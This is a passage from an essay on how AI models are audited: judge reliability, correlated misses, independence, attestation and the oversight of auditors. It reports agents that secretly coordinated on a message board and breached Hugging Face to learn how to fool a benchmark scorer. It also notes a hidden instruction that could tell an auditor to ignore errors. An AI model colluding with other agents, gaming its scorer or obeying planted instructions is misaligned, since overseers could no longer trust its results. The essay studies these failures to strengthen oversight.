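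People can also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge cleared, but this reveals much less about rare failures. Reading 300 transcripts at twenty minutes each takes 100 hours. If the readers find no lies, up to 1% of the cleared transcripts could still contain one, which would mean up to 30,000 missed lies in an audit of three million conversations. However, random reading can turn up kinds of lie that nobody thought to plant.

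Even when the errors are already known, a person or model has to judge whether the auditor found them. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, the 83.3% success rate means that Gemini 3.0 Flash, acting as judge, matched the auditors' findings to 20 of 24 known errors. The count was 19 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 17 (71%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers checked every match behind the 83.3% figure by hand and found none wrong. People can realistically do this check because comparing two descriptions of an error takes far less work than repeating the audit.

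Human re-examination can correct a mistake that several AI judges share. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) used AI judges to assess translations of English requirements into formal logic, and experts labelled about 600 of the same items. The experts initially disagreed about three items. They settled two of these after discussion, deciding that both translations were faithful, although the AI judges had taken the stricter view. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

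How closely an AI judge appears to match human judgment also depends on which cases people label. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research-integrity norms, two judge models agreed with each other on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. People then labeled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of wording the request. The judges agreed with the people least on the covert requests, where the people also agreed least with each other. A sample of mostly blatant cases would therefore have made the judges look better.

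Outsiders can also rerun an audit, which exposes accidents and selective reporting, but they need to know exactly how the auditors set it up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, and changed only the background material that the auditor agent could consult. Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average cheating score in one pairing from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. Giving it records of the target's answers on a related benchmark raised the score in another pairing from 1.7 to 6.1, and much of that increase also appeared when the researchers supplied only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions from what they both describe as the same audit because one had added a paragraph of background.

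A rerun with identical settings will repeat any blind spot the auditor has. Checks that use no learned model, such as a script that compares the model's claims about its tests with the log, are better in this respect, and anyone can read the script. The logic-translation study used fixed rules wherever it could and sent only the remaining cases to AI judges. It also left the easy cases out when measuring how often the judges agreed, because including them would have inflated the figure. However, a script checks only what someone wrote it to check, and it will be wrong if the log is incomplete.

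### When two checkers miss the same fault

Auditors often add a second AI checker to catch what the first one missed. This helps less if the two tend to miss the same things. A common-cause failure is a miss that two checkers share because they depend on the same component, such as an underlying model or a faulty log.

Suppose each checker misses a share *p* of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability *p*². If the misses have a correlation ρ, the probability is:

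*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each checker misses 30% of faults (*p* = 0.3) and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the second checker catches 70% of what the first one missed, which leaves 9% of all faults undetected. When ρ is 0.5, it catches only 35% of them, and 19.5% of all faults go undetected. When ρ is 1, it catches none of them, and 30% go undetected, although the second checker is just as accurate on its own as in the other cases.

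Larger panels need the same correction that Kaur applies to similar trials. If every pair among *n* checkers has a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent checkers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent checkers cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between checkers, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent checkers.

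Checkers that share no parts can still have correlated misses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program were written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, and programmers working separately will make mistakes on the same ones. AI checkers have this problem too, and they often share training data and software.

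### Nine judges with about two votes

Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite Kohli's (2026) finding, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine judge models from seven families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Kohli gave the judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For nine judges, the formula for the effective number of independent votes gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

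The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had erred independently, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

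Kohli estimates that human panels are worth four to six independent votes. This may overstate how independent people are, because the estimate uses labels drawn at random from the pool of 100 rather than the verdicts of particular individuals across many items. The definition of an error is also questionable for ambiguous sentences, where several judges may agree on a reading that a minority of people also chose. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

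None of these judges was doing an audit. Kohli found a similar figure, 1.99, for judges picking the better of two answers, but nobody has shown that it holds for judges looking for deception in long transcripts. Ghanem and Al-Bander round the result to two votes and derive a correlation of 0.44 from that. They describe applying it to audits as "indicative, not established".

The correlation between pairs of reviewers also doesn't determine how often everyone on a large panel misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit this point to Taiko Toeda, a commentator on their work, consider reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44. If the correlation comes from faults that every such reviewer is certain to miss, a panel of nine will have 4.64% of faults missed by all its members. If faults simply vary in difficulty, that figure is only 0.94%. Results from two reviewers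 would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to plant flaws and test panels of at least three to tell which explanation is right.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also be biased towards certain models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between answers from every pair of families, for 9,312 judgements in total. No judge assessed its own answers, but it did assess those of another model in its family.

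This bias is hard to measure because a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a gap of 7.6 percentage points that quality doesn't explain. By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A simpler comparison, between each judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral.

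Familiarity may partly explain the judges' preference for text from their own family. That text was about twice as predictable to them, word for word, and the measured preference fell by 61% when the researchers accounted for this. The order of the answers mattered even more. Swapping the two answers changed the judge's choice in 55.4% of cases, so the researchers averaged the results from both orders.

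Other studies differ on which judges have the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges preferred their own model family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of such preference, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. The size of the bias probably depends on the task and on how precisely the instructions define a good answer.

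In Anthropic's January 2026 audits, the three judges came from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, and the targets included models from all three. If each judge favoured models from its own family, averaging the scores would reduce the effect to about a third of its size. Grok 4 had no judge from its own family, so a small gap between its scores and another model's might reflect this bias.

Slater and colleagues chose judges from three families that included none of the auditors or targets. This avoids direct favouritism, though Kohli's results suggest that the judges may still make the same errors. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Higher agreement would not have shown that they were right, since judges can also agree because they miss the same faults.

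### Grading an auditor's independence

Accountants usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading three kinds of independence from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Protection of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, tools, safety filters and hosting | The system's own account |
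| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared learned component, or fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat | Records produced inside attested hardware |

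An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor would get a 0 if it used the audited model to judge that model's account of itself, however well protected the auditor was from the company's influence. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to defeat only one of the three protections.

This argument is weaker when nobody is cheating. An honest company's main risk is a blind spot, and a very different auditor may find it even if the company pays that auditor's salary. In one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team graded 1, 3 and 3 finds at least 51.6% of each type of fault considered, compared with 45.8% for an audit graded 2 on everything, even though the internal team's overall grade is lower. They sensibly advise auditors to publish all three grades and treat the lowest as a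 summary.

Their most quotable figure is that a conventional internal audit would detect only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Nobody measured this. It follows from a model with three assumed numbers:

- The audited system misses 10% of faults.
- An auditor from the same model family also misses 10%, and 90% of its misses have a cause that it shares with the system.
- The internal team reports 60% of what its auditor catches.

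Under these assumptions, the auditor catches 9.9% of the faults that the system missed, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the last two assumptions. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything the human team finds by its own checking. It shows how a shared model can undermine a second opinion, but a regulator should not quote 5.9% as the detection rate of any real audit.

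To get a very low correlation, they recommend fixed-rule checks for the findings that matter most. In their model, Kohli's result implies that up to 46% of a judge's misses have a shared cause, even when the models come from different vendors. Engineers who combine different kinds of safety electronics expect that share to be between 0.5% and 5%.

### Protecting the record

All these checks work only if the reviewers can see what really happened. If a developer deletes the transcript in which its model lied, even a perfect judge will miss the lie.

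A tamper-evident log makes such a deletion visible. The software computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each new record includes the previous record's hash, so if someone removes or edits a transcript, the later hashes no longer match. *AI Identity* (2026) describes systems that log changes to a model's training in this way. A developer who controls the whole log could still rewrite it and recompute every hash. To make this detectable, the developer can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, who would notice if the log no longer matched it.

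The log can still contain a record that was false from the start. Attestation addresses this with technical proof that a particular program or model produced a particular record. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner normally can't read or change. The computer's chip measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with a key that is supposed to never leave the chip.

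In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) put an AI auditor inside such an environment so that it could inspect a company's private files without revealing them. An outside party asks questions, such as whether the code implements a published method, and the auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With a limit of 40 questions, the answers can reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to reconstruct the code. The auditor and the company both sign a running hash of every file the auditor requests, so neither can later deny what the auditor saw.

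Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 computer-science papers. As a control, it was also given the wrong code for some papers, and it flagged the mismatch. Such controls are necessary because the signatures don't show whether the auditor's judgement is sound. A company could hide an instruction in its files for the auditor to ignore errors. Investigators could later find the instruction in the log, but the auditor might already have obeyed it.

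Using a more capable model can also reduce privacy. A small model can run entirely inside the sealed environment, but harder questions may need a stronger model elsewhere. The auditor then has to send some of the private data to that model's provider, and the local hardware would not attest what the remote model did with it.

Attestation depends on the security of the chip. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and the memory. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which most criminals lack but a developer has when the audit runs in its own data centre. Auditors can reduce the risk by running the test in a building they control or on hardware from several manufacturers.

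### Whether the audited model is the one in use

A company could also submit a well-behaved model for the audit and then give its users a cheaper or less careful one. Outsiders would struggle to detect this from answers alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their compressed versions, which cost less to run. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's standard questions and send only those to the genuine model.

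Auditors have stronger evidence when they can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but many providers don't reveal them. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines the harder case in which the provider answers only a small share of requests with a substitute model. An auditor who has the genuine model's weights can calculate how likely that model is to write each answer. But an unlikely answer doesn't prove fraud, because an honest provider may run the right model with different settings from the auditor's.

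Secure hardware allows a more direct check. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test in a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test software and the test questions. The statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a request, a second trusted environment confirms that the loaded model's hash matches the audited model's and signs the reply, so the user knows which model answered and how it scored.

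Their prototype processed about 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The researchers expect newer processors with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about a factor of five.

Because memory was limited, the audit used a compressed version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version on ordinary hardware. The protocol can prove that the compressed version was made from the full one, and a company could use this proof to audit the small version and deploy the large one. But the proof doesn't show that the two behave alike, so a regulator who wants to know how often the deployed model lies should insist on testing that version.

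The hash must cover more than the weights, since a new system prompt or tool can change the model's behaviour. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that loaded only a few of its rules without warning anyone. A hash of the package would have been correct even though the system lacked most of its protection. Auditors therefore need a record of what was actually running.

### What a genuine record can leave out

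A record can be authentic and still mislead readers about how much it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from a company that monitors public web addresses and signs a fingerprint of each page. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because their fingerprints, though valid, might have covered only the beginning of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit.

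The same company found that 298 pages had changed between visits, but 294 of them were still exactly the same length. A monitor that compared only lengths would have missed those 294 changes, even if it reported its comparisons accurately and its record was tamper-proof.

AI audits can fail in the same way. In one run by Slater and colleagues, the auditor agent wrote out its commands as ordinary text instead of executing them, so no audit took place. The judges gave the empty transcript the lowest possible score for bad behaviour, the same score a perfectly behaved model would get. Attestation would only have confirmed that the transcript was genuine. In another experiment, the provider's safety filter blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor under two of the three conditions. The researchers noticed and excluded its results for the behaviour being tested, but an automated report could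 easily have left out the blocked runs without saying so.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a statement of scope to every record that supports a conclusion. The statement would cover whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditors excluded and why. Without this statement, readers should treat the record as evidence only about the part the auditors observed.

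For the model in the regulator's example, the auditors might report in the statement that they planned 3,000 conversations, completed 2,940, lost 45 to refusals by the auditor agent and 15 to software errors, and drew all of them from programming tasks in English. The regulator could then ask whether the 45 refusals involved the most worrying scenarios. The statement takes almost no effort to produce and would often be more useful than another judge.

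Even a complete record may not help the regulator answer their question. If users complain that the model invents hotel bookings, 3,000 preserved conversations about programming are what Ghanem and Al-Bander call "well-attested irrelevance". The statement of scope would at least show the regulator that nobody had tested bookings.

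## Who appoints, pays and inspects the auditors

The company under audit usually decides whether anyone tests a particular task, such as booking hotels. AI developers typically choose their own evaluators, agree with them on what to examine, give them access and have a say in what is published. Each of these decisions can change the audit's result without anyone lying.

Suppose the developer in the regulator's example knows that its model is careful when programming but makes careless bookings. It can hire a firm that specialises in coding tools, and pay enough that the firm wants to be hired again next year. It can limit the contract to programming, or include bookings but provide a version of the model without the booking tool. If the auditors still find something embarrassing, the developer can publish a summary that omits it.

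In an automated audit, someone must also choose the models that act as auditor and judge, and must pay for the computing they use. The audited company may supply both the models and the computing, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents began breaching Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities.

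OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, to find out what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had found one another through a message board they built inside an internal store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be done in the intended way, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's servers how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

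The agreement allowed the investigators to publish its main terms, so outsiders can see who decided what. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they ran OpenAI's models on free credits from the company, which they estimated were worth about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had earlier proposed for such cases. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was worth asking because an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, but it is also the question most likely to produce an answer that suits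 OpenAI.

None of the seven asked whether OpenAI could have prevented the breach. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Much of the public criticism concerned those matters. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, traces the agents' misuse of the package store back to May and describes an outage on 4 July, after which OpenAI deleted the agents' messages and patched the flaw they had used. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says OpenAI missed several warning signs. A regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's internal controls would learn more from an investigation of those weeks than from a fuller account of the attack.

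OpenAI gave the investigators more access than the two days at its offices originally planned. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When that selection proved too limited, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They say the return visits led them to revise the report significantly, so if OpenAI had held them to two days, the public would have got a worse report and might not have known it.

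They could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask the company for data.

OpenAI had the right to redact the report, and in return it let the investigators state at the top whether it had removed anything important without an acceptable note in the text. They reported that it had not. According to one such note, OpenAI withheld some context about how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Outsiders cannot tell how much these changes mattered, and a published list of them would have helped.

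Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators had AI agents read most of them. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their AI assistants had deliberately misled them, but also say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

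One LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the use of the same model "laughably unacceptable" if models really do scheme together. Another noted that OpenAI had at least extended the investigators' access. Both have a point. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale of auditor independence, the investigation would score at least 2 out of 3 for control, because outsiders ran it without pay, but 0 for technology, and so 0 overall. That seems too harsh for a report that revealed so much. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's own account and found the outside one far more alarming.

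Even so, the outcome depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI was free to end the investigation after two days, and an evaluator who takes no money may still want to be invited to the next one. Nothing in the published report suggests that the investigators held back, but other evaluators and companies may behave less well.

### The White House Accord

Two months after the breach, the largest American developers promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is a party to it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes its four layers:

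- Internal controls that track what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone is fixing the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the issues.

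This structure is sensible and resembles the one large companies use for their accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) notes that the companies that signed already had several of the practices in place. It adds that existing guardrails don't always work, citing the Hugging Face breach.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore later audit them. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and their customers could not easily tell the difference.

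Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit from rules that favour accredited assessors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another working auditor, makes a similar appeal, arguing that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Established firms would like that protection. Their interest doesn't make the gap in the accord any smaller, but it is a reason to be wary of any particular qualification they propose, especially one that METR's researchers would fail and an accounting firm with no experience of language models would pass.

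The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The agreed dates do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

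The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an odd order because an audit needs criteria. The standards are also internal. If each company writes its own, it can make its audit easier to pass by setting easy standards. The board committee may meet before its auditor has anything to report.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether a company's safeguards work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire someone "to monitor model safety". An auditor of safeguards might read procedures, interview staff and test a filter. An auditor who monitors model safety would have to keep testing the models, which requires far more access. Automation makes this kind of work affordable. A company could hire either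 kind of auditor in December and say it had kept its promise.

The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine reports that the administration is considering giving it legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

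### Inspecting the auditors

Until 2002, large American accounting firms also reviewed one another's work, under the profession's own scheme. That changed after Enron, an energy company with false accounts, collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for other services, so it risked losing both fees if it objected to the accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies and punish bad work. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and put a committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, in charge of hiring and paying the auditors.

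Some of the best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from countries whose governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its internal controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the possibility of inspection seems to make auditors more willing to report bad news.

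Inspection has not made audits reliably good. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% a year earlier, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, these were experienced firms working to detailed standards in a profession more than a century old, and they knew they might be inspected.

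An inspector of AI auditors would have less to judge by than the PCAOB does, because nobody has agreed on what a competent AI audit includes. But unlike the PCAOB, it could send every audit firm a set of models, some with planted flaws and some without, and count the misses and false alarms. An accounting inspector cannot plant a fraud in a real company. With automated audits, this test would cost little, and the inspector could repeat it whenever a firm changed its auditor agent. The flaws would have to stay secret, and a good score would still be weak evidence that a firm can find flaws nobody planted. But the test would expose firms that find almost nothing, which the accord cannot do.

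### Changing who pays

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. The strongest evidence on what happens when that changes comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran it with the environmental regulator there and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors by lot and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

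Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The repeat measurements probably mattered a great deal, and they were possible because anyone with the right equipment can remeasure a chimney's smoke.

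For AI, the six companies in the accord could pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to assign auditors. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit, one a year for each company would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total, which the companies could afford. Finding auditors would be harder, because few groups can do this work, and a lottery among a handful of them would often pick one that has worked for the company before or wants to. The fund would also have to pay for computing. Otherwise, a formally independent auditor might again do most of its reading with the audited company's model, at a speed the company controls.

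### Accreditation

An accreditation body checks whether an auditor is competent and impartial before the auditor issues certificates. For AI, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which a company manages its use of AI. Accreditation would answer part of Desai's complaint, since accredited firms must show that their staff are qualified and that they manage conflicts of interest.

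A management system is a set of procedures, so a firm accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 can confirm that a developer assesses its risks and reviews the results. The accreditation does not show that the firm could find a hidden aim in a model, or that it would notice if its own judge model missed half of all lies.

Private testing standards are starting to fill this gap. The startup AIUC has released a standard called AIUC-1, and Desai describes a joint scheme with the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. SiliconANGLE notes that AIUC wrote the standard with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. Customers have good reason to want a say in the standard, but AI companies have an incentive to favor tests they can pass.

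### Government testing

Governments can test models without depending on the developer for income. The US government did a lot of this in 2026, with little public explanation. Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, recounts that in June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively off the market, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. President Trump had ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework, and major developers had not seen the details before a briefing in August.

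It is reasonable to keep test questions secret so that developers can't train against them, but the criteria and the consequences of failing can still be public. Without them, a buyer can't tell what a government review of a model means, and a developer that the government held back could fairly ask whether a competitor faced the same test. Government testers also have conflicts of interest, since the same administration may want its country's companies to win an AI race or may want to use the models itself.

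### Evaluators inside the company

Another remedy is to station outside evaluators in the company for long periods. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. The Hugging Face investigation combined elements of both. The investigators worked on site, so they could talk to nine researchers in some depth and ask for data they hadn't known to request beforehand.

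People who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to see things the staff's way. American bank regulators, who keep examiners inside the largest banks, rotate them for this reason. Those examiners also answer to the government, unlike evaluators from a private firm. In September 2026 Anthropic arranged to embed evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint group to sell services based on Anthropic's models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture's evaluators might do excellent work, but their employer could lose business if a finding damaged Anthropic's sales. Under the rules for financial auditors, a joint business like this would normally disqualify a firm from auditing its partner.

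### Who owns the tools

Anthropic dealt with another conflict of interest when it passed Petri to Meridian Labs. If a developer controls the tool that auditors use to compare its models with its rivals', people will suspect that the tool is biased towards the developer, even if it isn't. Having a nonprofit own the tool and making its code public removes most of that suspicion.

However, the tool's owner does not decide how an auditor uses it, and the models that act as auditor agent and judge still generally come from the companies whose products are under test. An auditor who wants to avoid the audited company's models can use a competitor's, but then confidential transcripts go to a rival. Running an openly available model on the auditor's own computers avoids both problems, but that model is less capable. For an investigation as sensitive as the one at OpenAI, it might have been worth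 using such a model to cross-check a sample of the transcripts.

### Who has to act on a bad finding

New York City has a law that requires audits and little else. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Unlike the accord, the city's rules define independence, excluding anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

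Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely replace human discretion and lets employers decide whether theirs do. An employer that would dislike the result of an audit can therefore conclude that it doesn't need one. The city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints, which few applicants would know to make. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. According to a December 2025 report, the state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

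Even a complete audit that found severe bias would not have forced an employer to change or stop using the tool. The law sets no limit on how much a tool may favour one group over another. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to bring a case.

A company needs audited accounts to stay on the stock exchange, so its managers cannot ignore a financial auditor who refuses to approve them. Suppose instead that an auditor under the accord finds in January that a model lies about its actions in one conversation in 1,000, and the company plans to release it in February. The auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company deals with the issue. The committee might delay the release, or decide that a warning to users is enough. Nothing published about the accord requires the committee to tell a regulator or the public.

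Board committees also vary in how far they can stand up to a chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can in effect decide who sits on the board. Desai worries that the developer will dispute a finding, or press the evaluator to narrow it, before the committee sees it. A contract could guard against this by giving the auditor the right to report directly to the committee and to say publicly if it resigns.

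Although the Hugging Face breach was an attack on another company by hundreds of agents, Goyal and colleagues note that it did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and submit the most serious to a deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Such logs would also give auditors a starting point that the company had not selected for the audit.

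Legislators could make some of this compulsory. Goyal and colleagues mention federal bills that would require audits of frontier AI companies. OpenAI published its own plan in June 2026, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026) in *Markup*. New York's experience suggests checking any such bill for what happens after a failed audit and who decides whether a company needs one.

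### Models that never leave the company

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI's products therefore had a protection that its research systems lacked, and the company could have done well in an audit limited to released products, even in the week of the attack.

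Rules differ on whether they cover models that companies use only internally. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the market, and one of its recitals excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If Open Magazine's summary is right, the accord covers training as well as deployment, so its controls should apply to internal models too. The December commitments do not specify whether the auditors will see internal models.

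An auditor could ask for a list of every model running with access to the company's systems, including those still in training, and compare it with records of computing use to find any omissions. Automated tests could then run on all of these models each night. Waiting until a model is finished would sometimes be too late. By Willison's timeline, the message boards began during a training run in May, when an agent whose task lacked a key file left a note in the package store asking whether anyone else had it.
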